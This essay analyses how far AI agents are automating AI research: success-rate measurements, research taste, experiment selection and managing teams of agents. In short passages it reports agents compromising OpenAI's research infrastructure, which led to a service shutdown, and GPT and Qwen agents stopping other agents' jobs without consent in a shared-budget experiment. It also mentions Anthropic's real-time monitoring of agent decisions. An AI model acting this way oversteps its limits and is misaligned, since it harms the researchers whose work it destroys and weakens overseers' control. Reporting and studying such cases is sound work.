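
Agents are also strong at parts of the Run phase. In one case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates the same work would normally have taken two to three days.

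Anthropic puts that job in its most open-ended tier, for problems where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Claude's success rate on the tier reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success only if Claude had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. The job was open-ended only in the sense that the engineer didn't know what was causing the crashes, since the goal of stopping them was clear.

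Once someone has fixed a goal and a way to score it, Claude can do much of the experimental work too. As a standard test, Anthropic asks each new model to make the code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-times figure alone.

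Anthropic's staff are still better than AI at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising when an approach is a dead end. Choosing problems belongs to the Decide phase, and the other two skills are part of analysing experiments. One researcher Owen interviewed in 2024 expected that deciding which results to trust would be hard to delegate, because when an agent reports that a new model design failed, the researcher has to work out whether the design was bad or the agent made a mistake. Better agents make fewer mistakes, but they also produce more results to check.

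We have the least evidence about the Communicate phase. OpenAI's logs show that its output grew along with that of the other phases, but a laboratory can produce far more status updates without its staff being any better informed.

### Problems with the measurements

OpenAI's finding that planning makes up a minimal share of agents' tokens is weaker evidence than it looks about how much of the planning agents do. Plans are short, so we would expect a minimal share whether agents do most of the planning or almost none. If an agent plans a project in 2,000 tokens and then writes 2 million tokens of code, planning is 0.1% of its output, even though the agent did all the planning.

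The success rates are also inconclusive, because OpenAI's September analysis covered only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish. A decision to drop one project in favour of another rarely has such an outcome, so the analysis probably excluded most decisions of that kind.

Success rates can also change because people delegate different work. Suppose agents did only two kinds of task, with constant success rates of 79% on monitoring and 25% on serving code. If monitoring went from a quarter of the tasks to half, overall success would rise from 38.5% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI saw a notable increase in monitoring between January and August, so this may explain some of the rise from 23% to 46%. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because in this example even going from no monitoring to a third of tasks would raise success only from 25% to 43%.

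Success rates can also understate agents' progress, because researchers hand over harder problems as they come to trust the agents. Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI does, removes only part of this bias, because tasks of the same length can also get harder.

Another weakness of Anthropic's index is that Claude did much of the measuring. Using a separate Claude model to assign the levels is a sensible precaution, but similar models may make similar mistakes. The records they work from could also underrepresent the work that AI is least involved in, because agents leave detailed logs, while two people who settle a research direction over lunch may leave no record.

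Another problem with measuring AI's share of the work is that AI changes which work gets done. One guess, in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. A commenter on the blog called the fraction of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure for this reason.

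That criticism seems too harsh for an index that follows the same kinds of task over time, but it is fair for raw totals. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were valuable, but Anthropic presents them as work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so they didn't save anyone four years of work.

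Epoch AI uses "streetlighting" to mean the habit of extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a lamp post because the light is better there. Epoch made its task list to counter this habit, but OpenAI used the list to sort tokens, which are very easy to count.

### Standard metrics and outside checks

Each company currently chooses its own measures. Anthropic counts a coding session as successful only if it needed no correction, while OpenAI's September success rate includes tasks where people stepped in. Readers can't use such figures to tell which company has automated more of its research.

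OpenAI argues that governments should require AI companies to track their progress towards RSI publicly, and it published its methods partly to encourage shared standards. Anthropic proposes that companies report three things: how much of AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. To assess oversight, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that its real-time monitoring had blocked about one in 47,000.

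Epoch AI's suggestions would do more to reveal weak non-research skills. Companies could survey researchers about how much AI helps with each type of task, so that "deciding what experiment to run next" is measured separately from writing the code for it. They could also sort their usage logs by the same types of task. Epoch AI split its list more finely around tasks that need research taste, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them. Such a survey would cover the right tasks, but it would still depend on researchers' own estimates, which tend to be too high.

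Common definitions won't help much if outsiders can't check the numbers. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of outside assessment. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had a high level of access and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who had seen all of it.

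Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff's work, so the results don't rely on AI companies' data. *Our latest work* reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI's work is not the same as training frontier models, but the result is evidence against the impression that agents can now do nearly any task that takes a person a few hours.

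### Inability or lack of delegation?

The Decide phase lags most clearly, along with the parts of Analyze that involve judging results. Serving code also lags, even though agents are supposed to be best at writing code. These gaps could exist because AI can't do the work well or because people haven't asked it to.

For serving code, the better explanation is that agents can't do the work reliably. OpenAI's researchers did give agents these tasks, and the agents completed only about a quarter of them unaided. The researchers may have handed over only the hardest tasks, but a rate that low suggests a real weakness.

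The absence of level 5 work is much weaker evidence that agents can't do it, because a company that insists on human approval will never reach that level, however good its agents are. At OpenAI, humans decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company also has safety reasons for restricting agents. In July 2026 it temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

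How much researchers use AI also depends on habit. The median OpenAI researcher went from modest use of agents to more than $600 of use a day in under eight months. The models improved over that time, but people were also learning which tasks to delegate. The use of AI for planning could similarly stay low for a long time and then rise suddenly.

Separating the two explanations for planning and judgement requires testing agents on decisions that people would normally make themselves. Anthropic ran a small test of this kind on real sessions from early 2026 in which researchers were investigating an open-ended problem with Claude. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models the session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the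 AI's next step was better than the researcher's.

Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choices 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But the researcher was known to have gone wrong at these moments, so any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. Anthropic also tested the models on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

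Both sets are unrepresentative, in opposite directions. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that every moment in a session belonged to one set or the other. Mythos Preview would then match the researchers overall only if they were going wrong about two-thirds of the time. Anthropic's researchers presumably do better than that, so the result points to a gap in judgement, though the gap narrowed noticeably in five months. The result is also consistent with Anthropic's assessment that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals, and with the poor judgement that agents showed in the NeurIPS study.

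The main reason people still do most of the planning is therefore probably that AI can't do it well enough, but the evidence for this is these small tests, not the low share of planning in OpenAI's logs. The tests also involve fairly small decisions. A poor next step in a debugging session wastes a few hours, and the rest of the session usually reveals the mistake. Choosing which experiments get a laboratory's scarce computing power is a bigger decision, and checking whether an agent chose well requires using that computing power on the experiments it chose.

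## Choosing which experiments to run

A laboratory has to choose its experiments before it knows which ones will work.

### From a list of ideas to a large run

Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas for improving its next model, and five of them would help at full size, but nobody knows which five. Testing an idea takes one unit of computing power on a small model and 20 on a large one.

Large tests of all 100 ideas would take 2,000 units of computing power, so the laboratory starts with a small test of each. Four of the five good ideas pass, but so do 19 of the 95 useless ones, because some changes help a small model but not a big one. The laboratory then gives all 23 a large test and finds four improvements, using 560 units in total, or 140 per improvement. More than two-thirds of that computing power goes to large tests of ideas that don't work.

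Better decisions could reduce this total at several points. If ten of the original ideas had been good, the same procedure would have found eight improvements at about 78 units each. A small test that let through half as many useless ideas would have saved 190 units. Stopping the failing large tests halfway would also have saved 190 units, though a researcher who stops runs early will sometimes reject a good idea that starts slowly.

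All of these decisions require research taste. TastyBench, a benchmark meant to measure it, separates strategic taste, which is choosing what to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to work on it. Drawing up a better list of ideas is mostly strategic, while designing the small test and deciding when to stop are tactical. An AI with good tactical taste but poor strategic taste could spend its time running well-designed tests of ideas that aren't worth testing.

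### Why taste multiplies computing power

The simplest way to write the value of taste is

useful results = number of runs × share of runs that turn out useful

If a laboratory has a budget of 100 runs and 5% of them are useful, it gets five useful results. Raising that share to 10% gives it ten, as many as it would get from 200 runs at 5%.

A researcher may need only an afternoon to choose an experiment that then runs on a thousand processors for a week. Automating that choice saves almost no labour, but choosing better could save most of the computing time.

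If agents let a laboratory propose and run twice as many experiments, but the share that are useful falls by half, the laboratory spends more to get the same number of useful results.

A laboratory where only 5% of runs are useful can improve at most twentyfold by avoiding wasted runs, because the useful share can't exceed 100%. Any further gain has to come from experiments with more valuable results, and nobody knows how much more valuable the best possible experiments are than good ones.

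### How an AI could acquire taste

Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI and research, treats taste as a stock, like a factory's machinery. A researcher or team builds it up by observing experiments, directly or through papers and conversations. It also wears out, because people forget things and, in a fast-moving field, the frontier moves away from the cases that shaped their intuitions.

One way to write this down is

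change in taste = e·X − δ·K

where K is the stock of taste, X is the number of experiments observed, e is how much the observer learns from each one, and δ is the rate at which taste goes out of date. Taste stops growing when K reaches eX/δ.

Observing more experiments raises X, and AI has large advantages in doing this. Copies of a model can share what they observe, so together they could take in far more experiments than any person does in a career. An AI company also has records of its failed experiments, which rarely appear in papers. But if research speeds up because everyone is running more experiments, the frontier also moves faster, which raises δ. If δ rises in proportion to X, the extra experiments leave the level of taste unchanged.

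Sourbut therefore puts most weight on e, the efficiency of learning. A researcher who draws the right lesson from three experiments doesn't need to run thirty. Sourbut thinks that adding people does little to raise e, and that doubling a strong team's taste is very hard. In the model, an AI that read every textbook and interviewed every expert would gain a large stock of taste, but only once, and that stock would then start to go out of date.

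An AI could also reason for longer about each choice. The crudest way is to generate many proposals and pick the one it likes best. If the quality of proposals follows a bell curve, each tenfold increase in thinking helps less than the one before. The best of 10 proposals will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

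Those figures assume a perfect judge. If the AI's ratings correlate only 0.5 with the proposals' true quality, the gains halve, and choosing from 1,000 proposals works no better than a perfect judge's choice from about a dozen. So an AI that is weak at judging ideas can't easily make up for it by generating more of them. Sourbut notes, however, that real reasoning can beat this crude method of sampling and selecting, because a good researcher revises and combines proposals instead of drawing new ones at random.

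### Taste in the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group behind AI 2027 published the AI Futures Model, a forecast in which taste does much of the work. Its central equation is

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

In the model, throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute, which are slight complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. As coding labour becomes more abundant, compute increasingly limits throughput, so the model's builders expect that an intelligence explosion, if one happens, will come mainly from improvements in taste.

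The model sets the median human researcher's taste at 1 and that of the best researcher in a thousand at 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for software improvements) doubles. When AI's taste passes a researcher's, AI takes over that researcher's choices. The company's taste is the average across everyone. With these values, the average changes as follows.

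| AI's taste, on the human scale | Company's average taste, relative to having no AI |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the median | 1.02 |
| Median researcher | 1.12 |
| One standard deviation above | 1.5 |
| Two standard deviations above | 2.1 |
| Best researcher in a thousand | 3.4 |

An AI with mediocre taste hardly matters in this model, and then over a fairly short stretch of progress it matters a great deal.

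Critics have objected to the model's averaging of taste. In a laboratory of 1,000 people, the three with the best taste would contribute only about 1% of the average, although they may set directions for everyone else. The model's builders largely accepted this objection. They had meant to replace the average but ran out of time, and they said a faithful version would have to track how much experiment compute each person or AI controls. The model also leaves out the possibility that people and AI choose experiments better together than either does alone.

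The objection could change the forecast a lot. Under the averaging rule, an AI that only matched the person with the best taste would more than triple the company's taste. If that person already made every decision, the same AI would add nothing. Real laboratories are somewhere in between, because their best researchers can't look at every small decision and copies of an AI could. But the averaging rule probably overstates how much a laboratory gains as AI approaches the level of its best people.

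Estimates beyond the human range are even less certain. Extending the scale to nine standard deviations above the median implies ideas about 50 times better than a typical researcher's, and one critic doubted that anyone could find such ideas. The model's builders reply that it includes limits on taste, so growth eventually flattens. They also ran a survey whose answers fit the assumed curve, but it had twelve respondents and covered only the human range.

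The model can produce what its builders call a taste-only singularity, in which progress keeps accelerating through better taste, without more chips or better coding. This requires m > β, where m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and β is again how fast ideas get harder to find. The condition resembles the one for labour, λ > β. With Eli Lifland's settings, a taste-only singularity occurs in 38% of simulations.

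The speed at which AI's taste improves is one of the parameters that most affect how soon superintelligence follows automated coding. The model's builders estimated it from how quickly AI had improved on various other measures, because nobody had a good measure of taste itself. They also assumed that taste improves with effective compute alone. If Sourbut is right that taste comes from watching experiments, a laboratory with plenty of effective compute but few experiments to learn from would acquire taste more slowly than the model predicts.

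### TastyBench

TastyBench was an early attempt to measure research taste directly. It tests whether a model can predict, from a description of a research idea, how influential the idea will be. It measures influence by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper collects citations.

The builders started with 200 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, published between January and March 2024, each with at least 20 citations. They kept only those that proposed improved training algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning, which left 38. Then they ranked these by average monthly citations over the 15 months after publication.

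A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea. The model under test picked the better idea from each pair it was shown, and the builders turned its picks into a ranking using Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. The score is the correlation between that ranking and the real one, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT 5.1 and some weaker open models did about equally badly with all three prompts the builders tried. In case one-line ideas left out too much, the builders also gave the judge a technical summary of 300 to 400 words for each of the 25 papers with suitable full text online, but this didn't help much.

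The best score they report is 0.525, which Gemini 2.5 Pro reached after reading each paper's whole introduction and methods section. But those sections often discuss the results, which nobody choosing an experiment would have. A judge who ordered two-thirds of the pairs correctly would score about the same. The builders treat 0.525 as a rough lower bound for superhuman taste and conclude that the models they tested didn't have it.

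They did not conclude that the models were worse than people, because no people took the test. They also consider citation velocity a flawed measure. A paper can collect citations because its authors are famous or its code is easy to use, neither of which matters to a laboratory choosing experiments.

The test also included only papers that had been published and cited at least 20 times, so models had to tell good ideas from very good ones. A laboratory mostly needs to tell good ideas from ones that fail, which may be easier. However, the models probably benefited from hindsight, since they came out in 2025 and their training data may have mentioned which of the papers became famous.

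A commenter suggested a less noisy test, which would ask a model how to attack DiffPure, a method of protecting image classifiers from doctored images. The model's training data would end just after DiffPure's release, and its proposal would be compared with DiffAttack, a later method that worked. The TastyBench team liked the idea but pointed out that it still treats what the field happened to do as the right answer, so a model that proposed a better attack that nobody had tried would get a low score.

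### Predicting results instead of citations

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) uses experimental results instead of citations. In its test, a model is given two ideas for solving the same problem and predicts which did better in experiments. The 1,585 pairs come from papers that appeared after the training cutoff of the base model, GPT-4.1, so it couldn't have memorised the answers.

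Ordinary frontier models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance. But when Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 other pairs of ideas and let it look up related papers, it picked the better-performing idea 77% of the time. On a set of language-processing ideas, it was right 64.4% of the time, while human experts were right 48.9% of the time, close to chance.

The result for the trained model is good evidence that AI can learn part of taste from records of past experiments, as Sourbut's account would predict. However, the model's accuracy fell to 63.6% on unpublished ideas, which are the kind a laboratory has to choose between. The result for the experts is more surprising. Perhaps people have less taste than they think, or perhaps they rely on things a short description leaves out, such as what happened when they tried something similar last month.

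Asking experts which ideas look good is a poor substitute for testing them. In a 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, researchers rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts. In a follow-up by the same three, 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, spending more than 100 hours on each. Once reviewers saw the results, ratings fell much more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the model's lead disappeared.

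One reader of this literature concluded that models already had about as much research taste as a doctoral student at a top university. The trained model's score makes that plausible for choosing between two written proposals. The conclusion is harder to support for research taste as a whole, because none of these tests measures how well a model decides how much computing power to give an idea or when to give up on it. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, so the low scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

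### Who had the ideas at OpenAI?

More recently, OpenAI interviewed its own researchers for its November 2026 report. They criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). When asked about a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the researchers said that people had come up with them. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

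This suggests that between one model and the next, agents went from carrying out ideas to contributing some of them. But the change is in who gets credit, which is hard to assign accurately. "Helped generate" could mean that Codex proposed something nobody had thought of, or that it ran the analysis in which a researcher noticed the pattern. Researchers also have some reason to understate a machine's part in their best ideas, and some reason to overstate it if their employer sells the machine.

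The interviews also don't show how much of GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement came from those insights. OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, show an unusually fast improvement in pretraining during 2026. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, suggests a more mundane explanation than AI research. In its account, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and fixing the problem in about March 2026 let it apply two years of human research all at once and then add its unused computing power. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but argues that anyone who credits AI with the improvement has to rule it out first. That seems right, and the interviews don't rule it out.

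One of the researchers said they had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last. A single remark is weak evidence, but it fits the small test at Anthropic in which Claude's suggestions improved noticeably in five months.

A general lack of original ideas is also becoming a less convincing explanation for agents' limitations. In October 2026 OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, along with formal versions of many of the proofs. Mathematicians can check a proof with few resources, but OpenAI still withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Nobody can check a proposed change to a frontier model without running an experiment. So an AI may have excellent ideas about training but be unable to tell which ones deserve a large run.

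### Can many cheap experiments replace good choices?

*Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*, an undated post by someone who worked on coding for Google's PaLM 2 model, argues roughly that choosing experiments badly may not matter if agents can run hundreds overnight. Its author tests models by asking them to reproduce an old workshop paper about evolving 3D shapes, whose most interesting part was the concept itself. The models have become much better at the coding, but the author hasn't seen one come up with a simple, neat idea like it, and says this may not matter much for automated research.

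Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, provided the best-known evidence for this view in March 2026. He maintains nanochat, a small open-source language model, and left an agent to improve its training code for about two days. The agent repeatedly changed the code, trained a small model, and kept the change if the model got better at predicting text. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. All of them also worked on a model with twice as many layers, and together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

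The result is impressive because Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand and thought it was in good shape. It is also a clear case of many experiments making up for weak judgment about which ones to run. Only about 3% of the changes helped, which would be a terrible record for a researcher who had to argue for each run, but it didn't matter here because each run took so little compute.

The method becomes a problem when each run needs a lot of compute. At that success rate, each improvement takes about 35 runs. If a run takes five minutes on one machine, an improvement takes about three hours, and doubling the success rate would save an hour and a half. If a run uses a thousand chips for a week, an improvement takes about 35,000 chip-weeks, and doubling the success rate would save about 17,500. Taste is therefore worth far more for large experiments than for small ones.

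A laboratory can avoid some of this cost by searching on small models and trying only the best changes on larger ones, as Karpathy did. This works only for improvements that carry over to larger models. Karpathy doubled the number of layers in a tiny model, which is a modest step compared with going from a small test to a frontier training run. If Josephson's finding holds generally, a search on small models would miss many of the most valuable improvements.

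False positives are also a bigger problem when retesting is expensive. If one useless change in 50 looks helpful by chance, a search through 680 useless changes will produce about 14 false improvements. Karpathy could filter these out by retesting the apparent improvements on a larger model, but a laboratory that can afford only one large run has to decide beforehand which small improvements to trust.

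*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, notes that OpenAI's researchers used about ten times as many tokens in the autumn as in July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. These figures, which come from OpenAI, cast doubt on the assumption that agents make experiments plentiful. A shortage of chips or larger experiments would explain the levelling off. The restrictions that OpenAI placed on its training systems in July and August, which sharply reduced one kind of training for a while, might also explain it. If chips are the reason, agents' extra proposals compete for the same number of runs, and choosing well becomes more valuable as agents improve.

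Running many experiments also requires a score for judging which ones worked. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a podcast with three researchers, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten distinguished automated research, which has a clear target to optimise, from open-ended science, where nobody can specify one in advance. According to 张's Chinese summary of the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远*, O'Neill's example was the origin of GPT. While DeepMind was trying to reach general intelligence through games, Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to train a model to predict the next word in a large body of text. Tuning a game-playing system would not have led to GPT, because the new idea changed what researchers were trying to improve.

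Leaps like that are rare, and a laboratory could make a lot of progress between them by tuning what it already has. But the lack of a clear score is a problem in more ordinary work too. Suppose a company wants a model that gives better advice on research. It could have agents maximise the ratings that another model gives to the advice, but they might find 20 changes that make the advice sound better without making it more useful. Somebody has to notice this and choose a different score. John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said in the same discussion that weak judgement still holds models back in research and engineering. He expects deciding what we want from AI systems to be the last part of the work that people still do.

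Karpathy expects the large laboratories to use the same method anyway, with swarms of agents tuning small models and passing the most promising changes up to larger ones. This would probably work well wherever changes can be scored reliably with little compute. It would also give the people in charge of the large runs far more changes to choose from, each with an agent's report on why it should be tested next.

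## Managing many agents and the people who direct them

Like a human team, a group of agents tuning small models needs someone to tell them what to tune, give them chips and read their reports. Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later, partly because people have to spend more time explaining things to each other. A laboratory can add agents far more quickly than it can hire people, so it can run into this problem sooner.

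### What a manager of agents does

Each part of the job gets harder in its own way as agents multiply.

| Part of the job | What goes wrong with many agents |
|---|---|
| Dividing the work | Pieces overlap, or one agent has to wait for another |
| Briefing | One mistake in a shared brief spoils every result |
| Allocating compute | Agents compete for chips without knowing whose job matters most |
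| Noticing trouble | An agent on the wrong track is easy to miss among fifty |
| Reviewing results | Results arrive faster than anyone can check them |
| Deciding who is responsible | Every agent finishes its own piece and nobody tests the whole |

An omission in a brief can affect every agent's results, even though briefing looks like the easiest of these tasks because one message can go to every agent. Suppose thirty agents test variants of the easy-to-hard data ordering, and the brief fails to mention that some of the test questions also appear in the training data. All thirty results will look too good, and the researcher in charge will be more inclined to believe them because they agree. In a group of thirty people, someone would probably have asked about the test questions.

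The manager can also be an agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions coding tools that already come with teams of agents, which share a task list and message each other. So we need to find out both how many agents a person can direct and how well agents direct each other.

### Why ten agents are worth less than one fast researcher

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to putting a researcher in a time warp, where they live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Cotra warns against picturing it as a team of ten, because a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one person. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same speedup.

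This is why the exponent λ in the growth model is below one. If λ is 0.6, ten researchers working at the same speed make only about four times as much progress as one. One researcher working ten times faster would make ten times as much progress, provided the experiments kept up.

Part of the loss is duplicated work. Suppose ten agents each pick one of 20 equally promising ideas at random, without consulting each other. On average, they will cover about eight. A single researcher fast enough to try ten ideas in the same time would cover ten, because they would remember what they had already tried.

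Copies of one model can do worse than random choice because they tend to make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents sent jobs to two resources. Resource A could complete six jobs and resource B two, so a group had to split up to complete all eight. When all the agents in a group were given the same number, 17 of 24 groups sent every job to A, and no group completed all eight. When the agents in a group were given different numbers, nine of the 24 groups completed all eight, although the total share of requests that went to A barely changed. These results are for one model, Sol, but a laboratory could easily test whether different numbers help other models.

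Waiting causes another part of the loss. If a project needs ten experiments in a row, and the design of each depends on the result of the last, nine of the ten agents will have nothing to do. They could prepare for every possible result, but the number of designs grows quickly. With two possible results per experiment, preparing the next three steps takes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 designs, of which the project will use three. A researcher who thinks ten times faster doesn't have this problem, but still has to wait for the experiments to run.

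Then someone has to check the results. Suppose a reviewer needs 15 minutes per result on average, and so can check 32 in an eight-hour day. If results arrive at random and some take much longer to check than others, a standard queueing formula gives

average wait = 15 minutes × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that is taken up. At 24 results a day, u is 0.75 and the average wait is 45 minutes. At 30 results a day, it is almost four hours. Above 32, the queue grows without limit. Adding a few more agents can therefore make little difference or a huge one, depending on how busy the reviewer already is.

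### How many agents OpenAI's researchers run

According to The Rundown AI, agents at OpenAI ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays (about 46 hours) per researcher per day in October 2026, after an elevenfold increase. More than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

Running that many agents is much less common outside OpenAI. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the top 1% of Codex users within the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day.

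These figures count running agents, which may be quite different from the number a person is managing. OpenAI's September report counted both the agents that researchers started themselves and subagents, which are agents launched by other agents. If the October figures do the same, a researcher with a peak of eight agents may have briefed only one of them. A daily peak could also last only a few minutes.

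OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how much agents are worth to them. In a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team to have frontier agents for three months.

Suppose 40% is the most this person would give up. If output is proportional to staff, the remaining 60% must each produce about 1.7 times as much with agents as without them. If a λ of 0.6 applies within the team, losing 40% of the staff reduces output by about 26%, so agents would need to raise output by about 36% to make up for it. Either gain would be large but well short of tenfold.

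I wouldn't put much weight on these estimates, though, because nobody in the survey had to lose a colleague. A team can also manage without some of its people for three months by neglecting work with later benefits, such as training new staff. Or respondents may have refused to give up more than 40% because their colleagues provide something that agents can't, such as good judgement about what to try. In that case, their answers understate how much agents speed up the rest of the work.

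A better survey would separate these possibilities. In a May 2026 survey of AI use, METR (2026) tried to distinguish "speed" uplift from "value" uplift, which it defined by what respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. The headcount question mixes the two. An experiment would be better still, but in a July paper METR (2026) considered it very difficult to run one that measures researchers' uplift accurately, so the available evidence is mostly self-reports.

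### When a team beats a single agent

Experiments are easier to run on teams made up entirely of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure on six benchmarks. Single agents and teams got the same computing budget, tools and prompts, because a team could otherwise beat a single agent just by using more computing power. Depending on the team, the agents worked independently, talked to each other as equals, or reported to a coordinator.

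The results varied widely by task. Teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can work on different parts of a question separately. On web browsing, teams whose agents communicated as equals did 9.2% better. But on a planning task in which each step had to fit with the ones before it, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

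Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the way teams share information. A single agent keeps its whole history in one memory, but a team has to condense that history into messages. The messages leave things out, and writing and reading them uses up part of the budget.

They also found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could get more than about 45% of a task right. If that pattern holds, teamwork will become less useful on any given task as models improve, and a laboratory will often do better to give its extra agents separate tasks. But the laboratory would probably also move on to harder tasks, where teams might help again.

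A coordinator limited the damage from mistakes. By one measure, teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a coordinator amplified them 4.4 times, because the coordinator caught some errors before they reached the final answer. But all the work has to pass through the coordinator, which can become a bottleneck.

These comparisons probably understate how well teams can perform, because a laboratory that adds agents usually gives them extra computing power, whereas these teams had to split a fixed budget. The AI models are also from 2025. The statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, but it picked the best structure for 87% of the combinations that weren't used to fit it.

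Even if its budget keeps growing, a team eventually loses efficiency to coordination. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents built software applications in teams of different sizes. As teams grew, token use per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while total token use kept growing. Eight isn't necessarily the best size, because token use doesn't measure the quality of the software. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests comparing what each extra agent adds with what it costs, as a firm would, including the cost of maintaining a larger system.

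### Agents with a shared budget

Paliskara and colleagues tested how well agents divide a limited computing budget among the people they work for. In their main experiment, between 4 and 16 researchers each gave an agent a queue of jobs to run overnight. The shared budget was too small for all the jobs, so the agents had to work out which mattered most. The score was the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible result.

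| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent acting for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent each, able to send messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent each, no messages | 7% | 2% |

Most agents in the larger teams did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol.

Agents running on GPT and Qwen models went too far, stopping or shrinking other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. This result is uncomfortable for a laboratory because the group gained, but some researchers would have found that another agent had killed their jobs.

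Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, helped the Claude teams at every size, even when the lead could only give advice. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outscored the single agent acting for everyone, but teams of sixteen still fell short.

In a second experiment, knowing the priorities mattered more than having a lead. Four agents each had a repair to merge into shared code before a release, and there wasn't time for all four. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the best possible value, against 92% for a single agent. When every agent knew the release manager's order of priority, and a lead announced at the start that the last repair would have to wait, the teams reached 97%. They did about as well with the priority order but no lead.

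But someone had already worked out the right order. In a laboratory, doing this is usually the hard part, because ranking experiments by value takes research taste. A lead with poor taste would assign all sixteen agents to the wrong jobs.

Each agent here also acted for a different person, so the set-up is more like several research teams competing for chips than one researcher with sixteen helpers who share a goal.

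### Who checks the whole?

Even agents with the same goal can fail if each looks after only its own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine on the same programming tasks. In the team, a project manager agent split the task into eight parts and gave each part to a different coding agent. The coding agents couldn't message each other.

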